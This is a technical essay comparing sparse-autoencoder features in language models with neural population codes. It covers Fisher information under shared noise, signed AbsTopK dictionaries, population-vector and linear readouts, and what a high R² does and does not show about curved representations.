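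None of these errors belongs in $\Sigma$, because a readout uses the features' activations, which the SAE computes before it reconstructs anything. For example, the eight-feature SAE with 90° ranges reconstructs points halfway between two features as lying well outside the circle, yet the two equal activations there identify the angle exactly. A readout can therefore be perfect despite a large reconstruction error. The error disturbs later layers only if an experimenter replaces the vector with its reconstruction.

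### Differences between dictionaries

Since features and their activations differ between random seeds, an analyst could treat each training run as a trial and compute a covariance over runs.

This variation between runs would be a poor substitute for noise, as the circle example shows (another derivation). Suppose each run produces eight evenly spaced features but rotates them by a random amount. Matching each feature to its nearest counterpart leaves a rotation between −22.5° and 22.5°. A readout fitted to one dictionary and applied to another would be wrong by exactly that rotation. Over many runs, these errors would have a standard deviation of 13°. But any one dictionary would give the same error at every angle, so a single prompt with a known angle would be enough to correct it.

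The variation across dictionaries from different runs is more like the difference between two animals than the difference between two trials with one animal. A readout fitted to one rat's place cells would not work on another rat's, but that does not show how precisely either rat represents its position. The variation also has no effect on the network. It does matter for deciding how far to trust a particular feature, which is a separate problem.

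Of the four sources, only context variability defines a suitable $\Sigma$ for a fixed network and dictionary, and it already includes interference from other features.

### What the experimenter holds fixed

A neuroscientist might object that neural noise correlations also depend on which attributes of the stimulus the experimenter fixes. If an experimenter fixes only the direction of motion, as Klam and colleagues did, differences in texture count as noise. Fixing the whole image removes those differences, but the animal's movements and attention can still vary. In monkeys, the pattern of noise correlations in primary visual cortex changes with the task, even when the images are the same.

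Neural noise may also have a deterministic source. In the lecture slides *NOT NOISY, JUST WRONG*, Pouget attributes the nearly Poisson variability of cortical neurons to the chaotic dynamics of networks in which excitation and inhibition are balanced. A chaotic system can be deterministic and still look random, because tiny differences in its starting state soon lead to large differences in its activity.

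The objection is right about the definition of noise, since in both fields $\Sigma$ describes the variation from whatever the researcher has not fixed. But unlike a language model's activations, a neuron's response still varies when the whole stimulus is fixed. This difference also affects what a readout could achieve, because the text that causes context variability is part of the model's input. Later layers can access that text through attention, so they may be able to correct for some of the variation. Neurons further along a pathway have no comparable record of the chaotic or random events that changed their inputs.

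### Why extra features do not add information

When context variability provides the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, correlations between features are unavoidable because an SAE computes all its features from the same vector. The example derived below shows how much these correlations matter.

Suppose a network represents an angle on a unit circle, and context adds independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to both entries of the vector:

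$$\mathbf{x} = (\cos\theta, \sin\theta) + \mathbf{n}.$$

The average vector moves a distance of 1 for each radian along the circle, and the noise has a variance of 0.01 in every direction. The Fisher information is therefore $J = 1/0.01 = 100$, which gives a threshold of 0.1 radians, or 5.7°.

Now place $N$ features at equal intervals around the circle, with $N$ at least 3 and activations

$$z_i = 2 + \mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{x}.$$

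Each feature has an average activation of $2 + \cos(\theta - \theta_i)$ and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The offset of 2 keeps the activations positive, so a ReLU would have practically no effect. The features are not sparse, but this makes the calculation easy.

Neurons could have exactly these averages and this amount of noise. If the noise in each neuron were independent, their contributions would add up to

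$$J = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\sin^2(\theta - \theta_i)}{0.01} = 50N.$$

Eight neurons would have a threshold of 2.9°, and 800 would have a threshold of 0.29°.

The features have the same profiles but can't reach this precision. Their noise comes from the same two numbers in $\mathbf{n}$, so the noise correlation between features $i$ and $j$ is $\cos(\theta_i - \theta_j)$. For neighbours in a family of eight, it is 0.71. Any two features whose directions are not parallel are enough to recover $\mathbf{x}$, and an analyst could then calculate the activations of all the others. The features therefore have $J = 100$ whatever the value of $N$. (For more than two features, $\Sigma$ again has no inverse, because their noise varies in only two directions. The calculation uses just those directions.)

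| Number of units | Neurons with independent noise | Features of one noisy vector | Neurons with both kinds of noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $J = 200$, 4.1° | $J = 100$, 5.7° | $J = 67$, 7.0° |
| 8 | $J = 400$, 2.9° | $J = 100$, 5.7° | $J = 80$, 6.4° |
| 24 | $J = 1{,}200$, 1.7° | $J = 100$, 5.7° | $J = 92$, 6.0° |
| 800 | $J = 40{,}000$, 0.29° | $J = 100$, 5.7° | $J = 99.8$, 5.7° |

Computing each feature's contribution from its slope and variance and then adding the contributions would overstate $J$ by a factor of $N/2$. With an offset of zero, a ReLU sets about half the features to zero at any angle, and the factor is about $N/4$. For the four-feature family from the introduction, the factor is 1, because only two features are active at most angles and their directions are perpendicular, which makes their noise independent.

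In this symmetrical example, a readout that ignores the correlations still gives the best possible estimate, but its predicted error is wrong. With eight features, the analyst would expect an error of 2.9° and get 5.7°. Klam and colleagues found that ignoring correlations in less regular populations can also make the estimates less accurate.

The limit applies to SAEs of every type and size, and it does not depend on the circle. A standard result in statistics is that no function of $\mathbf{x}$ can have more Fisher information about $s$ than $\mathbf{x}$ has. Sparse features can have less, for instance when a ReLU removes a difference that $\mathbf{x}$ contained.

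Features can still make information easier to use. Suppose one entry of a vector equals $s$ in half of all contexts and $-s$ in the other half, with a little noise. Its average is zero for every $s$, so the linear version of $J$ is also zero, even though $s$ can be read almost exactly from the entry's size. If one ReLU feature is active for positive values and another for negative values, their activations add up to the entry's size, so a linear readout can recover $s$. The features raise the linear Fisher information, but not above the total information in the vector, which a nonlinear readout could already use.

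The limit also applies only to the vectors the encoder receives. A crosscoder that reads several layers can combine information from all of them. Reading a later layer can also help, because attention may have brought in information from other tokens. This probably explains why adding heads from Haiku's second layer improved the character count.

### The same limit in the brain

Cortical neurons also receive their input from elsewhere. According to *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations*, a large cortical population inherits both signal and noise from a smaller population that feeds it, so adding cortical neurons cannot average out the inherited noise. *Revealing nonlinear neural decoding by analyzing choices* makes the same argument and concludes that "the brain cannot have more information than it receives".

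Moreno-Bote (2014), in *Information-limiting correlations*, identified the form that such noise takes. The harmful part moves the population's responses in the same pattern as a real change in the stimulus, so no readout can tell the two apart. If this part has variance $\varepsilon$, the covariance matrix is

$$\Sigma = \Sigma_0 + \varepsilon\,\mathbf{f}'\mathbf{f}'^{\mathsf T},$$

where $\Sigma_0$ covers all other noise. *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise* gives the resulting Fisher information as

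$$J = \frac{J_0}{1 + \varepsilon J_0}.$$

$J_0$ is the value without the harmful part. Even if $J_0$ grows indefinitely as neurons are added, $J$ cannot exceed $1/\varepsilon$.

The features on the circle are an extreme case. Noise along the circle looks exactly like a change in angle and contributes $0.01\,\mathbf{f}'\mathbf{f}'^{\mathsf T}$ to the features' covariance, so $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and the limit is 100. Noise towards or away from the centre changes the activations in a different pattern, which a readout can ignore. Because the features have no noise of their own, they reach the limit immediately. In the last column of the table, each unit also has independent noise, as one would expect in neurons, and these populations approach the limit gradually.

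The harmful part is much harder to find in the brain than in an SAE. Moreno-Bote notes that it is probably very small and hidden among correlations that do not limit information. *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations* therefore looked for it indirectly, by measuring how information grew with the number of neurons in mouse visual cortex, and found signs of a limit on information in recordings of hundreds of neurons. In other recordings, of about 20,000 mouse neurons, information did not level off and thresholds were as low as 0.3°, so any limit there must be very high. *Origin of information-limiting noise correlations* (Kanitscheider, Coen-Cagli and Pouget, 2015) identified noise in the sense organs as a possible cause, one that could strongly affect the cortex.

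Theorists also disagree about how general the formula is. Moreno-Bote proposed that only correlations of this form can limit information. *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise* argues that the original proof covered only certain covariance matrices, and proves the claim for larger and larger samples recorded from one fixed population. SAEs of different sizes are not such samples, because each is trained separately. But the limit for features doesn't depend on this assumption, because it follows directly from every feature being computed from $\mathbf{x}$.

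Fisher information can also miss large errors, because it depends only on the effects of small changes in the variable. Mahuas, Buffet and colleagues (2024), in *Strong, but not weak, noise correlations are beneficial for population coding*, found that information-limiting correlations always reduced Fisher information in a two-neuron model, but sufficiently strong ones increased mutual information, which measures how much information the responses carry across the whole range of stimuli. They attribute the difference to the curvature of the path that the responses follow. Curvature could matter for the character count too, because its curve twists through six dimensions. A large disturbance might move an activation vector from one stretch of the curve to another, and $J$ would not reflect the resulting error.

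Klam and colleagues' shuffling method would be a practical way to measure how shared noise affects the ten character-count features. An analyst could collect the features' activations on many tokens at two neighbouring counts, compute $J$, then recompute it after shuffling each feature's activations among tokens with the same count. If the two values differed greatly, precision estimates that treat the features as independent would be unreliable. Repeating the measurement with larger dictionaries would show whether the extra features make the count easier to read.

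## Positive and negative activations

A neuron cannot fire fewer than zero spikes, and in the usual kinds of SAE a feature's activation cannot be negative either. ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK all prevent negative activations, though TopK rarely has to remove any from the $k$ largest values, because in a big dictionary these are almost always positive. The numbers in the language model's activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ can be negative, and so can its projection onto any direction. Feature activations can take either sign only if the analyst builds a dictionary that allows it, called a signed dictionary.

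### Sparsity without the constraint

In *AbsTopK*, Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) show that sparsity and non-negativity are separate assumptions. They treat each activation as the answer to a small optimisation problem. If the encoder's weights give a feature the raw value $u$, a ReLU SAE's activation is the $z$ that minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(z-u)^2 + \lambda z, \qquad \text{with} \quad z \ge 0.$$

If the activation $z$ cannot be negative, its optimal value is $\max(0, u - \lambda)$, where $u$ is the raw value and $\lambda$ is the strength of the sparsity penalty. If $z$ can be negative and the penalty is $\lambda|z|$, the optimal value is $u$ moved towards zero by $\lambda$, stopping at zero. For $\lambda = 0.1$, a raw value of −0.8 then gives −0.7 instead of 0. The activations are still sparse, because any raw value between −0.1 and 0.1 becomes zero.

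AbsTopK applies this idea to TopK by keeping the $k$ raw values furthest from zero, with their signs, and setting the rest to zero. Zhu and colleagues wrote pairs of sentences that differed only in the word "man" or "woman", and found a feature that was positive for "man" and negative for "woman". A standard SAE needs two features with opposite decoder directions to represent both sides of such a contrast.

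Opposite directions need not have opposite meanings. Researchers have found SAE features for things like the Golden Gate Bridge, which has no natural opposite. The negative side of a signed feature for the bridge could represent something unrelated, and the analyst would then have to interpret two concepts under one label.

### Conflicting results on reconstruction

Zhu and colleagues trained TopK, JumpReLU and AbsTopK SAEs on two layers each of GPT-2 Small, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. AbsTopK had the lowest reconstruction error in most settings, and replacing the original vectors with its reconstructions degraded the models' predictions least. In a steering test on Qwen3-4B, AbsTopK roughly matched a method that requires labelled examples of the concept.

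They also claim that AbsTopK won on every probing and steering task, which slightly overstates their results. Across six tasks and eight layers, it scored best in 40 of 48 comparisons and tied for best in one. It won at all eight layers on two tasks. One was spurious correlation removal, which tests whether switching off a few features can remove an unwanted association, such as the one between gender and profession.

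Nelson and colleagues, whose work on reproducibility also used AbsTopK, found the reverse on real networks:

| Data | TopK error | AbsTopK error |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M (language) | 0.166 | 0.177 |
| DINOv2 (images) | 0.217 | 0.235 |
| Artificial, random directions | 0.447 | 0.318 |
| Artificial, clustered directions | 0.357 | 0.303 |

On Pythia-160M, AbsTopK also did worse than TopK at spurious correlation removal, scoring 0.330 against 0.381. Nelson and colleagues suggest that this test may favour TopK, because zero clearly means "absent" for a non-negative feature but is the midpoint for a signed one. That can't be the whole explanation, since AbsTopK did better on the same test at every layer in the earlier study.

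AbsTopK's success on the artificial data is weak evidence about language models. Nelson and colleagues built these data from 4,096 directions with activations drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, so about half the activations were negative. A non-negative dictionary would need two features for each direction, or 8,192, but the one they used had only 4,096.

For the real networks, they suggest that differences in training may explain the disagreement. A simple derivation, not a published result, supports looking for the cause in training or the encoder. Any combination of non-negative activations is also available to a signed dictionary of the same size, so allowing negative values could never increase the error if every input had the best possible activations. But AbsTopK's one-layer encoder chooses features by the absolute values of their raw activations, so a large negative value can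 displace a more useful positive one.

The training differed considerably. Nelson and colleagues used 512 million tokens for Pythia, about four times as many as Zhu and colleagues used for each SAE. Nelson and colleagues' dictionary was about five times as large as the activation vector, compared with 16 times for Zhu and colleagues, and about 1% of its features could be active at once, compared with 0.6%. Neither study shows which of these differences matters. For now, the gain in reconstruction seems to depend on the setup.

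### The circle with signed features

Signs change a feature family much more clearly than they change reconstruction error. (The calculations here are again derivations.) On the unit circle, two signed features with decoder directions $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ and activations

$$z_1 = \cos\theta, \qquad z_2 = \sin\theta$$

rebuild every point exactly. Each is zero at only two angles, so neither has a localized range. In Bhalla and colleagues' terms this is capture, since the same two features represent the whole circle.

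Two non-negative features can do this only if the decoder adds a constant, as in the earlier example with activations $1 + \cos\theta$ and $1 + \sin\theta$. Without the constant, they can reach only the points in the wedge between their directions. Three features 120° apart are enough without it, and in their sparsest code each is active over 240°.

The constraint alone doesn't confine even these three features to a limited range of angles. Their directions add up to zero, so adding the same amount to all three activations leaves the reconstruction unchanged, and a large enough amount would make every feature active at every angle. A sparsity penalty rules this out because the extra activity would increase the penalty without improving the reconstruction.

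The table gives the sparsest exact code for several dictionaries. For signed features, the last column uses the absolute value of each activation.

| Features on the circle | Where each is active | Mean total activity |
|---|---|---|
| 2 non-negative, with a decoder constant | everywhere | 2 |
| 3 non-negative | one arc of 240° | 1.654 |
| 4 non-negative | one arc of 180° | 1.273 |
| 2 signed | positive on 180°, negative on the other 180° | 1.273 |
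| 8 non-negative | one arc of 90° | 1.055 |
| 4 signed | positive on 90°, negative on the opposite 90° | 1.055 |

Each signed feature can replace two non-negative features that point in opposite directions. If the loss penalises total activity, a signed dictionary therefore still benefits from more features, and their ranges still narrow, but each feature responds on two opposite arcs, with opposite signs. So on this circle the sparsity penalty makes the arcs narrow, while non-negativity limits each feature to one arc. If the constraint is instead that only two features may be active at once, the cosine and sine features reconstruct the circle perfectly, and tiling it with more features brings no benefit.

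Michaud and colleagues found a plateau at about two features per dimension. If those two features cover the two directions along each axis, a signed SAE trained on the same points should level off at about one per dimension. The non-negativity constraint may also partly explain Bhalla and colleagues' finding that SAEs rarely capture a manifold, since the SAE types they trained normally have non-negative activations.

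### Non-negativity in models of neural tuning

Theorists had already linked non-negativity to tiling in models of the brain. In *Manifold-tiling Localized Receptive Fields are Optimal in Similarity-preserving Neural Networks*, Sengupta, Pehlevan and colleagues (2018) asked why place cells and many sensory neurons respond to only a small range of values. They studied a network that gives similar outputs to similar inputs. For inputs $\mathbf{x}_t$ and outputs $\mathbf{y}_t$, it minimises

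$$-\sum_{t,t'} (\mathbf{x}_t\cdot\mathbf{x}_{t'} - \alpha)\,\mathbf{y}_t\cdot\mathbf{y}_{t'}, \qquad \text{with} \quad \mathbf{y}_t \ge 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \lVert\mathbf{y}_t\rVert^2 \le \beta.$$

The threshold $\alpha$ sets which inputs count as similar, and $\beta$ limits the strength of the outputs. If the similarity of two inputs is above $\alpha$, the sum is smaller when their outputs point the same way. If it is below $\alpha$, the sum gets smaller as the dot product of their outputs decreases. For non-negative outputs, the lowest possible dot product is zero, which requires that no unit be active for both inputs. Distant points on a manifold therefore tend to activate different units.

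For inputs spread evenly around a circle, Sengupta and colleagues found a solution in which a unit with preferred angle $\varphi$ has the response

$$u(\theta) = A\,\max\big(0,\; \cos(\theta - \varphi) - \cos\psi\big).$$

$A$ sets the height, and the unit is active up to an angle $\psi$ on either side of its preferred angle. A ReLU feature on the circle has a profile of the same shape. The formula holds in the limit of very many inputs, and simulations with a finite number of units came close to it. Sengupta and colleagues found similar localized solutions for a sphere and for rotations in three dimensions.

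Setting $\alpha$ to zero separates the effect of the non-negativity constraint from that of the threshold (this step is a derivation). The angle $\psi$ is then 90°, so each unit covers half the circle, as in the four-feature family. Raising $\alpha$ narrows the ranges. If $\alpha$ stays at zero but outputs may be negative, the best outputs are the circle's two coordinates, cosine and sine, up to a rotation. As with the SAE features, non-negativity limits each unit to one arc, and a second setting, here $\alpha$, controls the arc's width.

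Simulations extend the result to less regular inputs. *A Spiking Neural Network with Local Learning Rules* (2019) trained 100 spiking units on 71 photographs of a shoe, each rotated 5° further than the last. Each unit came to respond to a limited range of angles, and together the units covered the rotation, although the network received only pixels. *Flexible Online Representation Learning Based on Similarity Matching* (2026) found localized responses in a related network even when the points were spread unevenly around a ring or grouped in four clusters.

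Non-negativity does not guarantee a single localized range, and it is not the only source of local structure. *Extracting grid cell characteristics from place cell inputs* used principal component analysis with the weights from simulated place cells constrained to be non-negative. The outputs resembled grid cells, whose many firing fields form a hexagonal pattern. *Learning an Efficient Hippocampal Place Map from Entorhinal Inputs* discusses a model that learned edge detectors from natural images using both sparsity and non-negativity, and attributes the edge detectors to sparsity. Pehlevan and Chklovskii (2019), in *Neuroscience-inspired online unsupervised learning algorithms*, note that edge detectors also emerge from independent component analysis, which doesn't need non-negative outputs.

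These networks also match similarities, whereas an SAE minimises reconstruction error, so the proof does not carry over directly. But it suggests how the constraint might shape the character-count features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their decoder directions show ringing, so the activation vector's projection onto one of these directions should peak at one range of counts, turn negative further away and then rise again slightly. A ReLU with a suitable offset would remove everything except the main peak. In a signed dictionary, the same feature might keep its negative values and look much less like a place cell.

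### ON cells, OFF cells and baseline rates

The nervous system often has to represent quantities that can be negative, such as the difference between the light at one point and the light around it. In the retina, ON cells fire more when their part of the image gets brighter, and OFF cells fire more when it gets darker. In the simplest model, for a contrast $c$,

$$r_{\text{ON}} = \max(0, c), \qquad r_{\text{OFF}} = \max(0, -c), \qquad c = r_{\text{ON}} - r_{\text{OFF}}.$$

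A later cell can recover the signed contrast by receiving excitation from one channel and inhibition from the other. A standard SAE's separate features for "man" and "woman" use the same arrangement. So does the four-feature circle, where subtracting the 180° feature's activation from the 0° feature's gives $\cos\theta$, and the other pair gives $\sin\theta$. The cricket's four wind-sensitive neurons also form two opposite pairs. A neuroscientist would therefore find what Zhu and colleagues describe as a fragmented concept quite normal.

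A single neuron that fires steadily at rest can also signal both signs, by firing more for one and less for the other. Neuroscientists often subtract this baseline rate before plotting a tuning curve, and the curve can then go below zero. The negative values are reductions in firing, which can't be larger than the baseline rate, whereas a signed feature has no such limit on its negative values. For example, a cell that rests at 5 spikes per second can drop by only 5, though it might rise by 50.

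The two features with activations $1 + \cos\theta$ and $1 + \sin\theta$ work like neurons with a baseline. The constant in the decoder subtracts the baseline, but total activity is still higher. An analyst comparing features with published tuning curves should therefore check whether the curves show raw rates, which correspond to standard features, or changes from baseline, which are more like signed features.

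### Preferred values and preferred axes

A simple way to read out a variable is to find the most active unit and take its preferred value. With signed features, choosing the unit by the size of its activation gives the same value for opposite angles. The cosine and sine features have activations of 0.87 and 0.50 at 30°, and −0.87 and −0.50 at 210°. The cosine feature has the larger activation in size at both angles, so the readout gives 0° each time. Adding more signed features doesn't help, because every activation on the circle changes sign between $\theta$ and $\theta + 180°$ while its size stays the same.

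Choosing the highest activation instead of the one with the largest absolute value also fails. At 210° the highest is the sine feature's −0.50, which would give 90°, an error of 120°. The readout has to find the largest absolute value and then use the sign to choose between the feature's direction and its opposite. The population vector avoids the problem because it multiplies each direction by its signed activation.

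The sign itself is a convention. Reversing a feature's decoder direction and its activation leaves their product unchanged:

$$(-z_i)(-\mathbf{d}_i) = z_i\,\mathbf{d}_i.$$

If a feature's decoder direction, encoder weights and offset all change sign, AbsTopK selects the same features and produces the same reconstruction. One training run could therefore produce a feature that is positive for "man", and another an equivalent feature that is positive for "woman". Nelson and colleagues count two such features as the same and align their signs before comparing runs. On the circle, reversing the sign moves the peak of an activation profile by 180°, so a signed feature has a preferred axis but no preferred value of its own. A ReLU feature cannot be reversed this way, because its activation would become negative.

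Averages are also less informative when activations can be negative. If a feature is positive in some passages that mention a certain year and negative in others, the values can cancel, and its activation profile then looks as if the feature never responded to that year. An analyst working with a signed dictionary should therefore plot the positive and negative parts separately, giving each feature an ON profile and an OFF profile.

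## Readout results that rest on average responses

The population vector uses only average responses, so it doesn't matter that a network gives the same activations on every run. The same is true of three other standard results about neural populations. A weighted sum of responses can recover a variable, neighbouring units can distinguish values much finer than their own width, and the distances between responses describe a code. But these results also make assumptions about how the units are spread and scaled, which an SAE need not satisfy. (The calculations with small examples in this section are derivations, not published results.)

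### The population vector

In *Primate Motor Cortex and Free Arm Movements to Visual Targets* (1988), Georgopoulos, Kettner and Schwartz studied 475 cells in the motor cortex of two monkeys that reached from a central point in eight directions. Each cell fired most for one preferred direction. To predict a movement, they represented each cell as an arrow pointing in its preferred direction, with a length that depended on its firing rate, and added the arrows to get the population vector.

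They also derived three conditions that together make the population vector point in exactly the right direction:

- Each cell's tuning is symmetric around its preferred direction.
- The preferred directions are spread uniformly.
- The baseline and depth of a cell's tuning are unrelated to its preferred direction.

The population vector's error depended heavily on how the responses were scaled. With raw firing rates as the lengths of the arrows, it missed the true direction by 34.1° on average. The researchers also tried five ways of normalising the rates. Four reduced the error to between 13.1° and 17.0°, and the fifth reduced it to 29.4°. Dayan and Abbott, in *Theoretical Neuroscience*, also normalise when they apply the method to the cricket's four wind-sensitive neurons, dividing each neuron's rate by its own maximum. In simulations with realistic variability, the error is about 6°.

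With SAE features, dividing by the maximum can create an error. In the four-feature circle, with features at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, an angle of 45° gives the first two features an activation of 0.71 each and leaves the others inactive. The arrows add up to (0.71, 0.71), which points to 45°.

Now suppose a larger dictionary replaces the 0° feature with two identical copies that split its activation equally. Each copy has an activation of 0.35, and the sum still points to 45°. But each copy peaks at 0.5 instead of 1. If the analyst scales every profile to its own peak, both copies rise to 0.71, and the sum becomes (1.41, 0.71), which points to 26.6°. With ten copies, the estimate would be 5.7°.

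The split breaks two of the three conditions because there are now two units at 0° and one at each of the other directions, and the units at 0° have shallower tuning than the rest. These two departures cancel out, but scaling each profile to its peak removes only the difference in tuning, so the 0° direction counts twice.

Uneven preferred directions can make a population vector inaccurate. Nerve fibres from the balance organs of the inner ear tend to prefer directions about 50° to either side of straight ahead. According to *Systematic Biases in Human Heading Estimation*, a population vector computed from these fibres can give biased estimates of the direction a person is moving. *Population coding in mouse visual cortex* found that the population vector was the least accurate of the readouts it tested, because the neurons favoured some directions over others and because many had two peaks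 180° apart, so that arrows in opposite directions partly cancelled.

Features for calendar years have the second problem too. If a feature responds to 1943, 1953 and 1963, but most strongly to 1953, it adds an arrow for 1953 whenever the text mentions 1963.

An analyst can avoid all these errors by using each feature's decoder direction as its arrow and leaving the activations unscaled. The sum is then the SAE's reconstruction, apart from the decoder's constant:

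$$\sum_i z_i\,\mathbf{d}_i = \hat{\mathbf{x}} - \mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

Splitting a feature into copies leaves this sum unchanged, and the convention that sets the scale of the activations doesn't affect it either.

This sum doesn't need evenly spread features either, as long as the SAE reconstructs the circle accurately. Suppose a fifth feature is added at 45° and each activation is still the cosine of the feature's angle to the input, with negative values set to zero. For an input at 30°, the sum then points to 37.4°, because the first quarter of the circle is crowded. But the reconstruction is also almost twice as far from the centre as it should be. To reconstruct the circle accurately, the SAE must have lower activations in that quarter, which removes the bias.

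On the circle, the direction of the sum is the angle itself, but most variables need one more step. For the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gurnee and colleagues describe projecting the activation vector onto the six-dimensional subspace that holds the curve, then finding the nearest point on the curve. The count at that point is the estimate. An analyst can do the same with the sum of the features in place of the activation vector.

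The population vector therefore still works as long as its arrows are decoder directions multiplied by the original activations. The version that uses preferred values and scaled profiles fails as soon as a feature splits. This failure is easy to overlook because scaled profiles are convenient to plot. Gurnee and colleagues scale every activation to the feature's maximum. Three of their features cover about the same range, 20 to 45 characters, so a population vector built from the scaled profiles could count that range up to three times.

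### Fitted linear readouts

A more general approach is to let regression choose the weights. One early step in this direction, the optimal linear estimator, corrects the population vector for uneven preferred directions. *Decoding arm speed during reaching* gives its formula as

$$\hat{\mathbf{v}} = (B^{\mathsf T}B)^{-1}B^{\mathsf T}\mathbf{r},$$

where $\mathbf{r}$ lists the normalised firing rates and each row of $B$ is one unit's preferred direction. The matrix $B^{\mathsf T}B$ records how crowded each direction is, and its inverse reduces the weight of crowded directions. If the preferred directions are uniform, the estimator performs the same as the population vector, as *The influence of non-stationarity of spike signals on decoding performance* notes.

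On the circle with the split feature and scaled profiles, this formula improves the estimate from 26.6° to 36.9°, but the correct angle is 45°. The formula requires responses to follow a full cosine, including its negative half. The 180° feature would then have an activation of −0.71, but the ReLU sets it to zero.

A regression on the features' actual activations avoids this difficulty because it can learn to average the two copies and subtract the 180° feature, which gives the cosine of the angle exactly. Subtracting the 270° feature from the 90° feature gives the sine.

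These weights are specific to one dictionary. Suppose an analyst fits a readout to the four original features, then applies it to the split dictionary with the second copy left out. The 0° direction contributes only half as much as before, and the estimate at 45° becomes 63.4°. Refitting the readout brings the estimate back to 45°. Linear readouts therefore still work after a change of dictionary, provided the analyst refits the weights each time.

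The accuracy of the fitted readout mostly reflects the activation vector rather than the features. If a probe on the reconstruction has weights $\mathbf{w}$, then

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \sum_i z_i\,(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{d}_i) + \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

If a dictionary reconstructs the vectors perfectly, a linear readout of the vectors with weights $\mathbf{w}$ can be matched by a readout of the features that gives each one the weight $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{d}_i$, where $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the feature's decoder direction. The features must therefore allow at least as good a linear readout as the vectors do, however the dictionary divides the manifold. They may allow a better one, because a ReLU can turn a nonlinear relationship into a linear one.

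An analyst should therefore fit one readout to the features and another to the activation vectors, and compare their errors on new text. If the two do equally well, the features kept the variable, which good reconstruction already implied. If the features do worse, the dictionary has probably lost some information about the variable. New text is essential because a dictionary can have more features than the dataset has examples. Bhalla and colleagues used 199 prompts about years and dictionaries of at least 32,768 features. If 199 of those features varied independently across the prompts, a regression could fit any set of 199 numbers perfectly, including random ones.

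### What a high R² shows

A linear probe can also be accurate when the representation is curved. Gurnee and colleagues' linear probe for the character count has an $R^2$ of 0.985, but they warn that this does not mean Haiku represents the count along a single line. The average vectors follow a curve in six dimensions.

Half a circle is enough to show how this can happen. Let a variable $\theta$ run evenly from −90° to 90°, with activation vectors $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$. The best linear readout uses only the sine, and its accuracy is

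$$R^2 = \frac{96}{\pi^4} \approx 0.986.$$

This value happens to be almost the same as Haiku's. The semicircle is curved enough that 16% of the variance in its points lies in the second dimension, but the $R^2$ stays high because the sine keeps rising with the angle, though more slowly near the ends. A helix can have an $R^2$ of exactly 1, however tightly it winds, if position along its axis increases linearly with the variable. Haiku's curve looks like a helix in its first three principal components.

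The readout's errors contain more information than its $R^2$. On the semicircle, the errors are systematic, with the readout giving 73° when the true angle is 90° and 52° when it is 45°. Plotting the errors against the angle would reveal this pattern. But average vectors spaced unevenly along a straight line could produce the same pattern, so the analyst also needs to check how many dimensions the vectors occupy.

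The shape of these representations affects what the network can compute. An attention head compares two tokens by applying a linear transformation to each vector and multiplying the results. Gurnee and colleagues point out that if the count and the line width each lay on a single straight line, this product would amount to count times width, which keeps growing with the count and has no peak where the line of text is about to end. Haiku instead rotates one set of positions against the other, which requires a curve. An analyst who stopped at the $R^2$ would have no reason to look for this rotation.

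A fitted readout also finds only the variable the analyst fits it to. Gurnee and colleagues began with linear probes and patching, before they looked at any features, and made little progress. They had not yet separated the character count from the line width, and in hindsight some of their probes targeted a mixture of the two.

### Values finer than a profile's width

Each of the cricket's four neurons responds to half of all wind directions, yet the population vector is off by only about 6°. Dayan and Abbott show that the error is smallest when the wind blows from one neuron's preferred direction. That neuron's two neighbours are then at the edge of their ranges, where their responses change fastest with direction.

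The ten character-count features in Haiku work in a similar way. For illustration, take the two that cover about 35 to 55 and 45 to 65 characters, and suppose that each profile is a triangle with a height of 1 that peaks in the middle of its range, at 45 and 55. At a count of 48, the activations are 0.7 and 0.3. Their weighted average of the two peaks is

$$\frac{0.7 \times 45 + 0.3 \times 55}{0.7 + 0.3} = 48.$$

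Both features are 20 characters wide, but a weighted average lets them identify a single character together. Dayan and Abbott derive this average as the best estimate for a population of neurons with Poisson noise and bell-shaped tuning curves of equal width. In the example, it works simply because one activation falls as fast as the other rises.

Dayan and Abbott also point out that, in a weighted average, a unit whose preferred value is far from the true value can cause a large error with very little activity, because the formula multiplies its activity by that distant value. If a feature that peaks at 130 characters had a stray activation of 0.05, the estimate would move from 48 to almost 52. Feature splitting also causes errors. If the first feature split into two copies and the analyst scaled each to its peak, the estimate would drop to 46.8.

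Interpolation fails if only one feature can be active at a time. On the four-feature circle, the strongest feature activates at 0.94 at both 20° and −20° from its decoder direction. With the other features switched off, both angles get the same reconstruction, which must be wrong for at least one of them. Interpolation should work less well when an SAE shatters a manifold than when it dilutes one, because shattered features overlap less.

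Activations can also vary in overall strength, which complicates a readout based on the ratio of two features. Gurnee and colleagues treat the length of the vector in the count subspace as the model's confidence in its count, so some variation is likely. In the ReLU SAE with eight features that each cover 135° of the circle, the 45° feature is 83% as active as the 0° feature at 15°. If the activation vector were half as long, the fixed offset would remove a larger share of both activations, and the ratio would fall to 50%. A readout calibrated at full length would map that ratio to −1°, an error of 16°. The sum of decoder directions would point to 14.7°, compared with 14.4° at full length.

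Under these conditions, interpolation still works regardless of how many features cover the manifold. If the value of the variable can be read from the reconstruction, it can also be read from the activations, because the decoder computes the reconstruction from them. The width of an activation profile therefore doesn't measure the resolution of the representation. For example, the network may still distinguish 40 from 50 even if one feature responds to every count from 35 to 55.

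A feature's narrow profile does not show that the network is precise, because finer features cannot add information that the activation vector lacks. For neurons, a narrower tuning curve can improve precision, depending on the noise and on how many neurons encode the stimulus.

### Distances between responses

Neuroscientists often compare populations by how far apart their responses are. Kriegeskorte and Wei define the representational geometry of a population by the distance between its average responses to every pair of stimuli:

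$$d(s_1, s_2) = \lVert \mathbf{f}(s_1) - \mathbf{f}(s_2) \rVert.$$

Here $\mathbf{f}(s)$ lists the average responses of all the neurons to the stimulus $s$. If some directions are noisier than others, the formula needs a correction. The distances form a table with one row and one column for each stimulus. Renumbering the neurons or rotating the whole set of responses doesn't change the table, so researchers can compare two animals, or a brain and a computer model, without first matching individual neurons.

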